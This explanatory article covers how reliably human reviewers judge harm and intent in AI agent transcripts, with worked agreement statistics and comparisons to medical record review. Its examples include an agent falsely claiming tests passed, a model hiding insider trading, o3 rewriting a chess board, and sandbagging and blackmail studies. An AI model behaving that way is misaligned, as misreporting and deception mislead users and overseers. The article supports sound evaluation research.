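# How reliably human reviewers judge harm and intent in AI model transcripts

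## What reviewers judge and how their agreement is measured

Human reviewers read AI transcripts to decide what an AI system did, whether it caused harm and whether it misled anyone. A transcript is the written record of one session, including the user's messages, the model's replies, the commands the model issued through its tools, the results of those commands and sometimes the model's reasoning text. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups review transcripts, often to find out how a model behaved during a test. Medicine has a similar but older practice called chart review, in which doctors judge past care from the patient's record.

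Two careful people can read the same transcript and reach different verdicts. How often they disagree depends on the question they are answering, and the usual statistics for measuring agreement can give very different results for the same set of verdicts.

### Five questions about one transcript

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) to fix a bug in how a program reads dates and to run the test suite before finishing. The agent opens two files, changes four lines, and reports that the bug is fixed and all 42 tests pass, but no command in the transcript runs a test.

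A reviewer may only have to say what happened. In this example, the reviewer can easily search the tool calls for a test command and will find none. But an incomplete log can make the reviewer's answer wrong. If the tests run automatically whenever a file changes, and the log omits that process, the agent's statement could be true. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) advises analysts to confirm that the log covers everything they need, and names missing context as the most common obstacle.

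Whether the false report did harm depends on facts that may not be in the transcript, such as whether the fix worked anyway, whether the programmer reran the tests before shipping, and whether the program schedules lunches or insulin. Reviewers also need to know whether a risk of harm counts or only an actual loss. Two reviewers who answer that differently can disagree even if they read the transcript the same way.

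Reviewers may also rate severity on a scale. The human graders in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gave a transcript a 2 for a clear violation and a 3 for an impactful one. On such a scale, the unrun tests would plainly score at least a 2, and reviewers would disagree about whether they deserve a 3.

The programmer now believes something false because of what the agent wrote, which counts as deception under a definition that requires only a false belief. A stricter definition also requires that the model knew the belief was false, so a reviewer using it must decide whether the agent had registered that no test had run.

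Intent is what the model was aiming at. Three transcripts can end with the same sentence but give reviewers different evidence of intent. If the model writes in its reasoning that the test suite is slow and the programmer will never check, most readers would call the report deliberate. If the session is 300 messages long and an earlier run of the same tests did pass, the model may have carried a stale result forward. If the transcript contains no reasoning text, the reviewer has only the actions and the final message to go on.

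People who run these reviews already treat factual questions differently from questions of judgment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in its short guide *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* that one annotator can check whether an agent generated valid code, but judging whether an output was harmful may need several. Caban (2026) found a similar difference in *Measurement Without Validity*, for which he and three language models each coded 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the four raters scored 0.83 on which agreement statistic a paper reported, a fact printed in the paper, and 0.54 on whether that statistic suited the study's design. These figures do not carry over to people reading transcripts, because the material was research papers and three of the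 four raters were language models, but people reading transcripts probably also agree more on what they can look up than on what they have to interpret.

### How grading works in practice

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts from safety tests, many equivalent to dozens of pages. No team reads that much text closely, so people read a sample.

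A random sample is the simplest, but analysts often want a more targeted one. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by staff of AISI, its American counterpart and several research groups, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest oversampling rare but important categories. They also recommend looking at runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. They say some transcripts need a full reading, while for others it can be enough to read the start and end, or five turns either side of a moment of interest. In the example above, however, a reviewer who saw only the final few messages could not tell whether tests had run earlier.

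Reviewers then need a rubric. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* defines one as a procedure, written in ordinary language, for deciding whether, or how strongly, something is present in a log. To write one, the analyst starts with a general question, reads transcripts, narrows the question to specific conditions, and checks the rubric against human review of transcripts not used in drafting it. Simple word searches are a poor substitute. Dubois and colleagues tried to count refusals in a set of hacking exercises by searching the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few refusals and missed others, because models refuse in many different words.

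*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) shows the whole sequence, from revising a rubric to automated coding. The researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot that helped young adults think about their careers had obeyed its instructions, and they had 17,930 conversational turns to review. Two people coded the same 40 turns, compared results and revised the rubric where they had differed. They then independently coded 200 new turns, half from the chatbot and half from participants. Where they gave the same code, it became the reference label, the verdict treated as correct. For a 1-to-5 rating, the team used the average of the two scores instead. The researchers tested four language models against these labels and used the ones that passed to code the remaining turns.

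A language model in that role is a model judge. Its accuracy is measured against the reference labels, so errors in the labels distort the accuracy figure. This project dropped the turns on which the two human coders disagreed, keeping between 86% and 96% of turns for each yes-or-no code. The models were therefore never tested on the cases the human coders found hardest.

Models now do much of the routine reading. At the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several models score each transcript. Each model also gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the messages it relied on. CAISI combines the verdicts and has reported results for detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Before judging the conduct, the models also receive the score from the test's own grader, which shows how the task turned out.

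The consequences of a reviewer's mistake depend on how the judgment is used. AISI describes two uses, which are acting immediately on a problem, such as a tool that the agent could not reach, and turning transcripts into data for statistical conclusions about how models behave. A mistaken flag does little harm in the first use because someone will look again, but in the second it goes straight into the published rate. Caban points out that benchmark scores are then used to justify deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance.

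### Cohen's kappa, worked through

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of transcripts on which two reviewers gave the same verdict. Its weakness is that some matching happens by luck. Two people flipping coins match half the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, and his statistic, kappa, is still the one most reports give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

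Chance agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each flagged transcripts at their own overall rate but picked them at random. The numerator is the reviewers' actual agreement minus chance agreement, and the denominator is perfect agreement minus chance agreement.

For example, two reviewers might read the same 1,000 transcripts and flag those in which the model deceived someone. In the first case, deception is rare. Both reviewers flag 10 transcripts, each flags another 20 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 950. They agree on 960 transcripts, or 96%. Each reviewer flags 30 in total, or 3%. By chance, they would both flag 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of the transcripts and both leave 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409 unflagged, so chance agreement is 0.9418. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418) = 0.0182 ÷ 0.0582, or about 0.31.

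If deception is common instead, with 480 transcripts flagged by both reviewers, 480 by neither, and again 20 by each reviewer alone, raw agreement is still 96%. But each reviewer now flags half the transcripts, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa is 0.46 ÷ 0.50 = 0.92.

| | Rare behaviour | Common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag | 10 | 480 |
| Only the first flags | 20 | 20 |
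| Only the second flags | 20 | 20 |
| Neither flags | 950 | 480 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 94.18% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Positive agreement | 33% | 96% |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When a behaviour is rare, reviewers answer "no" for almost every item, so they agree on nearly all items by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an extreme example in which one of two labels applies 95% of the time. Two raters should then match on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

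The low kappa in the rare case reflects a real weakness, although statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa a "kappa paradox". Of the 50 transcripts that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only 10. Positive agreement, which is twice the number both flagged divided by the total number of flags, is 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. If a developer acted on the first reviewer's 30 flags, the second reviewer would have agreed with only a third of them. Raw agreement is high mostly because neither reviewer flagged the other 950 transcripts, and it tells the developer very little about whether the flags can be trusted.

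Kappa is also sensitive to small changes in verdicts here. If the second reviewer changes 10 of 1,000 verdicts, turning five disagreements into joint flags and five into joint passes, raw agreement rises by one percentage point, to 97%, while kappa rises from 0.31 to 0.48.

*TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests from records of deployed agents, collected two human ratings for each of 84 instances. The annotators agreed on 81% of them, with a kappa of 0.31. The published figures imply that both annotators passed 6 instances, both failed 62, and they disagreed on 16. Passes were rare, and the annotators disagreed on nearly three instances for every one they both passed.

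Prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is the standard correction. It sets chance agreement at 50%, which reduces the formula to twice the observed agreement minus one. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, apply it to two veterinary eye specialists' judgments of whether dogs were fit to breed. The specialists agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because there was only one eye that both failed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77, which is the PABAK for both versions.

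PABAK's constancy is also its flaw, because it contains no information that raw agreement lacks. Two reviewers who never opened a transcript and each independently flagged 3% of them at random would match 94.18% of the time and have a PABAK of 0.88, with an expected kappa of zero. Critics cited by Kowalska and colleagues object that the adjustment describes an ideal situation rather than the one that produced the data. Kowalska and colleagues recommend PABAK only alongside ordinary kappa and positive and negative agreement. For the dogs' left eyes, agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on failures, and these figures are more useful to a breeder than either kappa or PABAK.

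Nepal and colleagues ran into the same problem with one of their rarest codes, "challenge", for turns in which the chatbot raised a doubt the person had not raised. Kappa between the two human coders was 0.34 and PABAK was 0.86. With 100 turns, those figures are possible only if both coders marked the same 2 turns, one coder marked 7 more, and neither marked the other 91. One coder therefore had a lower threshold for marking a challenge, which a reader could not tell from either figure alone.

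### Other statistics for other designs

Cohen's kappa fits two fixed reviewers who each judge every item and choose between unordered categories. Much transcript review does not look like that.

Fleiss's kappa allows three or more reviewers, who may change from item to item provided that the number per item stays the same. It calculates chance agreement from all reviewers' pooled verdicts, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each reviewer's own rate. The difference is usually small, but using individual rates means that systematic disagreement can raise Cohen's kappa, which Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) criticize in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. If all 40 disagreements in the rare case above come from the first reviewer flagging too much, Cohen's kappa rises from 0.313 to 0.322, while Fleiss's stays at 0.313.

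Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows any number of reviewers and missing verdicts. On an ordered scale, it can also count a small disagreement as less serious than a large one, which matters for severity ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the steps into account and 0.48 when it treated every mismatch as equal. Weighted kappa similarly accounts for the size of disagreements between two reviewers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* compares its graders' severity scores using a version that penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores.

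For numerical scores, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between items with the variation from reviewers and error. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms, one for the reliability of a single rater and one for the reliability of a panel's average. The panel figure is generally higher because averaging partly cancels out individual quirks, so readers who see only that figure learn little about how reliable one reviewer is.

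Rank correlation measures only whether two reviewers put the items in the same order. If one reviewer scores three transcripts 1, 2 and 3 for severity and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their rank correlation is a perfect 1.0, although they gave no transcript the same score. Their single-rater intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 0.33. If the policy is to escalate every transcript scored 3 or above, the first reviewer escalates one and the second escalates all three.

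Many evaluations of AI agents report no chance-corrected agreement statistic. Caban found none in 26 (47%) of the 55 papers he examined. He chose the papers to cover a range of failings, and five of them involved no rating, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole field.

### What counts as good agreement

Most papers describe kappa values with labels from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted a consistent vocabulary for discussing one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". On their scale, agreement between the two reviewers in the worked example is "fair" when deception is rare and "almost perfect" when it is common,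 even though the number of disagreements is the same.

Krippendorff's own guidance is stricter. He asks for an alpha of at least 0.800 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. Caban proposes 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for scores used to decide on deployment or compliance. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* compares two rival sets of labels for the intraclass correlation, one of which calls a value of 0.70 "good" and the other "moderate". It adds that there is no standard acceptable level.

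The 0.80 threshold is a convention, not a mathematical result. The sensible threshold depends on how the verdicts will be used, as the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says. A team sorting transcripts for a second look can accept much lower agreement than a regulator deciding whether a model may be sold. The estimate also has a margin of error. For the newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff put the probability that the true alpha was below 0.70 at about 1%, and below 0.80 at about 95%, so whether the data pass depends on which threshold the reader uses.

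### Agreement, accuracy and the same reviewer twice

These statistics all measure reliability, which is whether repeated judgments match, not validity, which is whether the judgments are right. If both reviewers of the coding agent read only its last message and record that the tests ran, they agree perfectly but are both wrong. *Measuring what matters in healthcare* states that reliability statistics "are not evidence of validity". Kowalska and colleagues mention that two examiners can also follow the same guidelines and misread a definition in the same way. A shared rubric makes shared errors like this more likely, because it passes its author's mistakes on to everyone who uses it.

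Disagreement tells us more about accuracy than agreement does. When two reviewers split on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong, so the 40 splits in the worked example mean at least 40 errors among 2,000 verdicts. Both reviewers could also be wrong in any of the 960 matches, so the total could be much higher. Someone can check the machine to see whether the tests ran, but there is often nothing outside the reviewers' own judgment to show whether the model meant to mislead. In those cases, people use agreement as a substitute for accuracy because it is all they can measure.

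The agreement discussed so far is inter-rater agreement, which compares different people's verdicts. Intra-rater agreement compares one reviewer's verdicts on the same item at different times. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that researchers routinely report it in essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnostics, but in AI work they found it "completely missing from human annotations in existing benchmarks". They studied the grading of summaries and chatbot answers, not of long agent transcripts, which would take even more work to read in full a second time.

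Inter-rater agreement can be low because reviewers have different standards or because they apply the same standard inconsistently. If two reviewers share a standard for deception, and each applies it correctly 90% of the time and errs at random on the rest, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of transcripts. A manager might mistake the shortfall for a dispute about what deception is and spend weeks rewriting the rubric. Yet each reviewer would also match their own earlier verdicts only 82% of the time, which would show that the definition wasn't the problem. More careful reading, or a majority vote among several reviewers, would help more than a new rubric.

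Caban could make this comparison for his three model raters because he ran each of them five times. On the factual question of which statistic a paper used, each model's codes were between 95% and 100% stable from run to run, so the disagreement came mostly from differences between the raters rather than random variation. Making the same comparison with people requires giving them transcripts they have already judged, after enough time that they no longer remember their answers.

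## Four views of how far to trust human verdicts

When two reviewers disagree about a transcript, a team might rewrite the rubric, add a third reviewer or publish both verdicts, depending on how far it trusts human judgment. People who work with transcripts, patient records and ratings hold four main views on how far to trust it, and these views conflict less than they first appear to.

### Expert reading as the standard

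Many evaluators regard a careful expert with a good rubric as the best judge available. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists "gold standard quality" among the strengths of human graders and recommends calibrating model judges closely against experts. Once a model judge agrees well with the experts, Anthropic considers occasional human checks enough. METR hand-labeled transcripts for its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) because it had nothing to test its automated monitors against. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) also compared their automated scores with their own hand labels.

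The best argument for this view is that an automatic grader checks only what its designer anticipated, while a reader can notice that the grader is wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. On another test, a grader with the reference answer 96.124991... rejected 96.12. A model judge can make similar mistakes, and someone else has to catch them.

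Anthropic acknowledges that reviewers get tired and differ from one another. It recommends making the question clearer until "two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict". That works for test designers, who can rewrite or drop an ambiguous task. But an investigator deciding whether a deployed agent deceived a customer cannot drop the incident, so this view also depends on experts agreeing about cases that nobody designed to be clear.

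### A verdict as a measurement with error

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, treat a verdict like an examiner's mark on an essay, which reflects the examiner as well as the essay. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two common distortions. Severe raters give low scores to everything, and raters prone to "centrality" avoid the ends of the scale. If a severe rater grades one AI model and a lenient rater grades another, the difference between the raters looks like a difference between the models.

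Their solution is to estimate each rater's severity and subtract it, using a formula called the many-facet Rasch model:

log(P(k) ÷ P(k−1)) = output quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. Item difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a given criterion, and the threshold reflects how that rater uses that step of the scale. The model sets average severity at 0. If a rater of average severity is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4, the right-hand side is 0. For a rater with a severity of 1 and the same thresholds, it is −1, so when choosing between those two scores this rater gives the 4 27% of the time. A rater with a severity of −1 gives it 73% of the time.

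An analyst can estimate raters' severity only if their work overlaps. If only one person reads a model's transcripts, no statistical method can distinguish a harsh reviewer from a badly behaved model. Correcting for severity can change which system ranks first, as it did when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the correction to 15 raters' scores for news summaries. However, the correction measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so it cannot remove a mistake that they all make.

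Errors distort counts of rare events even more. The physicians Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer raised this objection to estimates of hospital deaths from medical error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain deception, and a reviewer catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the other 990, or about 30. The reviewer judges about 97% of the transcripts correctly but reports 39 cases of deception, nearly four times the true number. If three such reviewers made independent errors and decided by majority vote, they would report about 12.

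An analyst who knew the reviewer's error rates could also correct the count by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (3.87% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) = 1%, the true rate. But measuring those error rates requires transcripts with known answers, which may not exist for questions about intent.

### Disagreement as information

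Researchers on rater diversity argue that many questions about harm have no single right answer, whereas the previous two approaches assume that each transcript has one and that disagreement obscures it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish noise, which comes from inattention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that arises because people must draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. They place labelling tasks on a scale. At one end are tasks with a single correct answer, such as counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document. In the middle are tasks that guidelines can define well but that include some ambiguous items, such as saying what a blurry image shows. At the other end are judgments on which they expect reasonable people to differ, such as whether a sentence is sexist.

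Suppose ten people read a chatbot's dieting advice, and six call it harmless while four call it harmful. A majority vote would label it "harmless", just as if all ten had agreed. If those four are the only ones who have had an eating disorder, the label omits the most useful fact in the data, which is that everyone with that experience judged the advice harmful. DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that many people from different backgrounds rated for safety, keeps the individual ratings for this reason.

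Stricter rules do not necessarily help. Kraus and Kroll retell how a research team classifying violence on television concentrated on getting its coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping that few viewers would recognise as measuring violence.

Kraus and Kroll think some stray answers should be discarded, because people misread questions on subjective tasks too. It is hard to tell a misreading from a real difference of opinion, but a difference is more likely to be real if verdicts vary with the reviewers' backgrounds or if reviewers give the same answer when they see the item again. Kraus and Kroll still had to make a single decision when they chose between two content filters. They surveyed 80 people who resembled the product's users, averaged the answers and picked the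 stricter filter, although agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21). Keeping the disagreement forced them to ask whose opinions should count.

### Evidence of acts and evidence of intent

The fourth view is that reviewers can give much firmer verdicts on acts than on intent. For example, anyone can check whether the coding agent that claimed 42 passing tests had run any, but its intent is harder to determine.

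Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), all at AISI, make the fullest case for this caution in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They examine research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals people did not intend, and compare that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson taught a gorilla, Koko, more than 1,000 signs. By 1978 many specialists thought they were close to a breakthrough. But the researchers had mostly watched the animals, interpreted the signs themselves and written down the most impressive ones, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Some had raised the animals like children, and all stood to become famous if they were right.

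The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast too. He then reviewed videos of every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Similarly, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic early in the 20th century, but was responding to his trainer's breathing. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated demands for an orange. The duller explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until food arrived. After Terrace published, funding for the field dried up.

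Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming, beginning with its reliance on anecdote. In one often-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. A single striking transcript also can't show whether the behaviour would happen again. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a tennis player calling a good serve out, which might be a mistake if it happens once, so only a pattern of bad calls can show that the player is cheating.

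Their next complaint is that many studies have no control condition, a comparison run that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one well-known study, researchers instructed or trained models to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so. That result fits deliberate concealment, but it fits equally well with models following instructions. In a study of chess, the researchers' definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the agent might be trying to confuse its opponent. It might also have played badly. (For one model, o3, Summerfield and colleagues accept the charge of cheating, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.)

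They also argue that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so people can mistake a menacing story for evidence. For example, it sounds alarming when a model wavers between conflicting instructions about finishing a task and shutting down, but the same wavering over which of two desserts to recommend would worry nobody. Some scenarios also push the model towards the bad act. In an experiment where a model blackmailed an employee, the designers had closed off other ways of reaching its goal.

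Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to mental vocabulary that the results do not support. One paper reported that models "know" when someone is testing them, because they could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. But an image classifier that can sort indoor scenes from outdoor ones does not know whether its own computer is indoors. In another study, a model playing a company assistant failed to tell auditors about a request to write favourable comments. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but the model may never have classed the request as unethical. Summerfield and colleagues use the stricter definition of deception, under which the system must know the truth, and they advise caution with the word when an experiment cannot establish that the system knew. They also compare models to actors, because we learn little about what actors would do at home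 from watching them betray friends on stage.

Each of these criticisms has a counterpart in ordinary transcript review. Someone chose which transcript the reviewer would read, and the reviewer usually sees no comparison run. For the coding agent, a useful comparison would be a run of the same task with a test suite that finishes in a second. If the agent still falsely claimed to have run the tests, saving time would be a poor explanation, and a habit of ending reports with a cheerful line about tests would be a better one.

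The argument has limits. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they concede that the comparison with apes fails because AI abilities grow quickly. They criticise experiments but do not measure whether reviewers agree less about intent than about acts. Not every purpose requires a control condition. If a developer claims that its model never disables a safety check, one genuine transcript of the model doing so refutes the claim, whatever the motive. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that scheming experiments are often unrealistic and lack hypotheses, but maintains that the results point to behaviour worth worrying about.

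Intent is also hard to read from a transcript for a more basic reason, which is that a claim about intent is partly a claim about what the model would have done in other circumstances, and a transcript records only one set. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may understand what its owner will believe, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. To find out, someone has to change the situation, for example by having the owner act sceptical, and see whether the dog changes its approach. Observers can at least assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and work out its beliefs from what it does, but they are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model.

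Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn this into a rule for researchers. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour causes, and why it happens. Claims about intent need the last kind, which comes from changing something and observing the effect, and researchers should downgrade any such claim that lacks it. They argue that the rule doesn't require waiting for proof before acting, which could be disastrous if the danger is real, because evidence of behaviour alone can already justify monitoring, investigation and incident reports.

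### When the reasoning text states the aim

The main reply is that some models write down what they are trying to do. In one experiment, a model managing a stock portfolio made an illegal trade on a tip. Before reporting to its manager, it wrote in its reasoning, "I can't admit to acting on insider information". A reviewer needs little theory about the model's mind to interpret that. Smith and colleagues, who are generally pessimistic about labelling deception, accept that where a model clearly states an intent to deceive, the label is "generally unambiguous". They add that the models of 2025 struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them out, so the written reasoning helped the models carry out such plans.

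Summerfield and colleagues call such reasoning text suggestive but warn that it may reflect only part of the process behind an answer. Models have changed their answers to match a hint without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. This weakens conclusions drawn from what the reasoning omits more than conclusions drawn from a confession. Smith and colleagues point out that reviewers who require a written confession before calling anything deceptive will label every unconfessed deception as honest.

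A stated aim can also belong to a role the model is playing. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the role of a guard hiding a security breach from the president, it wrote stage directions about its posture and its "steady and firm" voice. They doubt it was trying to fool anyone. The stock-trading model was also playing a role, so they are unsure about that case too. But users deal with whatever character the model is playing. If the model regularly plays an assistant that lies about its work, the assistant's aims matter to the user even if the underlying system has none.

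### Which views fit together

Someone can accept expert reading as the standard without ruling on intent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, refined its model judge's rubric by checking the judge's results against the researchers' own reading and a small hand-labelled set. To identify overstated success, the judge considers whether a reasonable user would come away with a false picture when the agent had the accurate one available. The rubric includes the line "The test is not whether the assistant lied on purpose". Intent can still affect the severity rating, because reasoning text that shows the agent knew its claim was false counts towards a severe rating. But an invented test result can count as severe without such evidence.

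Pooling verdicts also works well alongside expert review, but it helps less with judging intent, because reviewers may all infer the same wrong motive from one ambiguous sentence.

The sharpest conflict is between researchers who correct for differences between raters and those who want to preserve them. In the diet example, the Rasch model could treat the four people who saw harm as severe raters and subtract their severity, which would remove the disagreement a diversity researcher wants to keep. Kraus and Kroll's scale suggests choosing the approach by question, so that researchers correct for rater differences when judging whether the agent ran the tests but keep the spread of opinion on whether a joke was cruel. This division is harder to apply to the many questions in between, such as whether medical advice was dangerous, because they mix facts about risk with views about how much risk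 is acceptable.

### The factual questions that divide them

Some of the remaining disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on facts that researchers can measure:

- How far do trained experts agree? If two experts nearly always reach the same verdict on hard cases, one expert's labels can serve as a standard. If they often split, anyone who counts from a single set of labels has to correct for error first.
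- Does agreement fall when the question moves from harm to intent? The fairest test would give the same reviewers both questions about the same transcripts. A large drop would support restricting verdicts to acts. If reviewers agreed just as poorly about harm, singling out intent would make less sense.
- Does knowing the outcome distort the verdict? A reviewer who knows that the agent's change crashed a server may judge the agent's earlier choices more harshly. Pooling would not fix this, because everyone who knew about the crash would tend to err in the same direction.
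- What do training and extra reviewers repair? Extra reviewers can cancel out random slips, but it is less clear whether training teaches people to see what they had missed or only to share a habit, as the television coders did.
- What can a noisy human standard certify? Suppose a model judge matches a human reviewer's labels 85% of the time, and a second human reviewer also matches them 85% of the time. The judge could be as fallible as the second reviewer, or it could be right in most of the cases where it differs from the first, and the agreement figures alone cannot settle which.

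## How far doctors agree when they review patient records

For more than thirty years, doctors have measured how often they agree when they review one another's patient records. They usually judge whether medical care injured the patient and whether someone should have done better, so their results show how agreement about blame compares with agreement about harm.

### The Harvard method

Most of this research borrows its method from the Harvard Medical Practice Study. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (1991), Brennan, Leape and colleagues estimated how often hospitals in New York State injured their patients in 1984. They counted an adverse event when medical care, rather than the illness, caused an injury that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled on discharge. Negligence meant care below the standard expected of physicians in their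 community. Both ideas come from the law on compensation for injuries, because the researchers wanted to inform a dispute over malpractice suits.

In New York, nurses and medical-records analysts first checked 30,195 randomly sampled records for 18 warning signs. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a later study with the same design, gives unplanned readmission, an unplanned return to the operating room and unexpected death as examples. The New York reviewers found at least one sign in 7,817 records, and no physician read the other 22,378.

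Two physicians then independently reviewed nearly all the flagged records. Each scored, from 0 to 6, how confident they were that care had caused an injury. Those who scored above 1 also rated the patient's disability, judged whether there had been negligence, and rated their confidence in that judgment. If the two disagreed about an adverse event, a supervising physician reviewed the record independently and decided. An average confidence of 4 or more counted as a finding. Using this threshold, Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of admissions involved an adverse event and 1.0% involved one due to negligence.

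Two of their cases show the difference between adverse events with and without negligence. One patient had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The patient needed the test and the doctors did it properly, so this was an adverse event without negligence. In the other, which the reviewers called negligent, doctors performing an abortion perforated the patient's uterus and tore her colon without realising it, then sent her home in severe pain without examining her.

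When supervisors rescreened 1% of the records, they found that the first-stage screeners had caught 89% of those that should have gone forward. Teams that use a model or a keyword search to choose which transcripts people read will also miss some cases, and need a similar check.

*The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a systematic review, covers eight studies and 74,485 records. All eight used the two-stage method, although some required a confidence score of at least 2 to count an adverse event and others required at least 4. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, still describe record review as the gold standard for research on medical error.

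### Agreement on harm and on fault

To test reliability in New York, a second team reviewed all 318 flagged records at two hospitals. The two reviews matched on adverse events in 89% of records and on negligence in 93%. After correcting for chance agreement, however, they agreed much less on negligence (kappa 0.24) than on adverse events (kappa 0.61).

As in the example of rare deception, most of the raw agreement on negligence came from records that neither review flagged. One review found adverse events in 48 records and the other in 56, with 35 in common. They found negligence in 13 and 16 records, with only 4 in common.

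Some of this disagreement was about how strong the evidence of negligence had to be. When Brennan and colleagues counted any evidence of negligence, instead of requiring that negligence be more likely than not, kappa rose to 0.49. They also note that only two teams took part in the test and that an earlier pilot with more physicians had produced better agreement.

A larger test found no better agreement on negligence. Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates*, compared three independent reviews of 500 records from Utah and Colorado. Kappa was 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events and 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent ones. The National Academies' *To Err Is Human* (2000) had extrapolated from record reviews of this kind, in the New York and the Utah and Colorado studies, to estimate that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000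 Americans a year. Thomas and colleagues found that the rates behind such estimates changed substantially depending on how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be.

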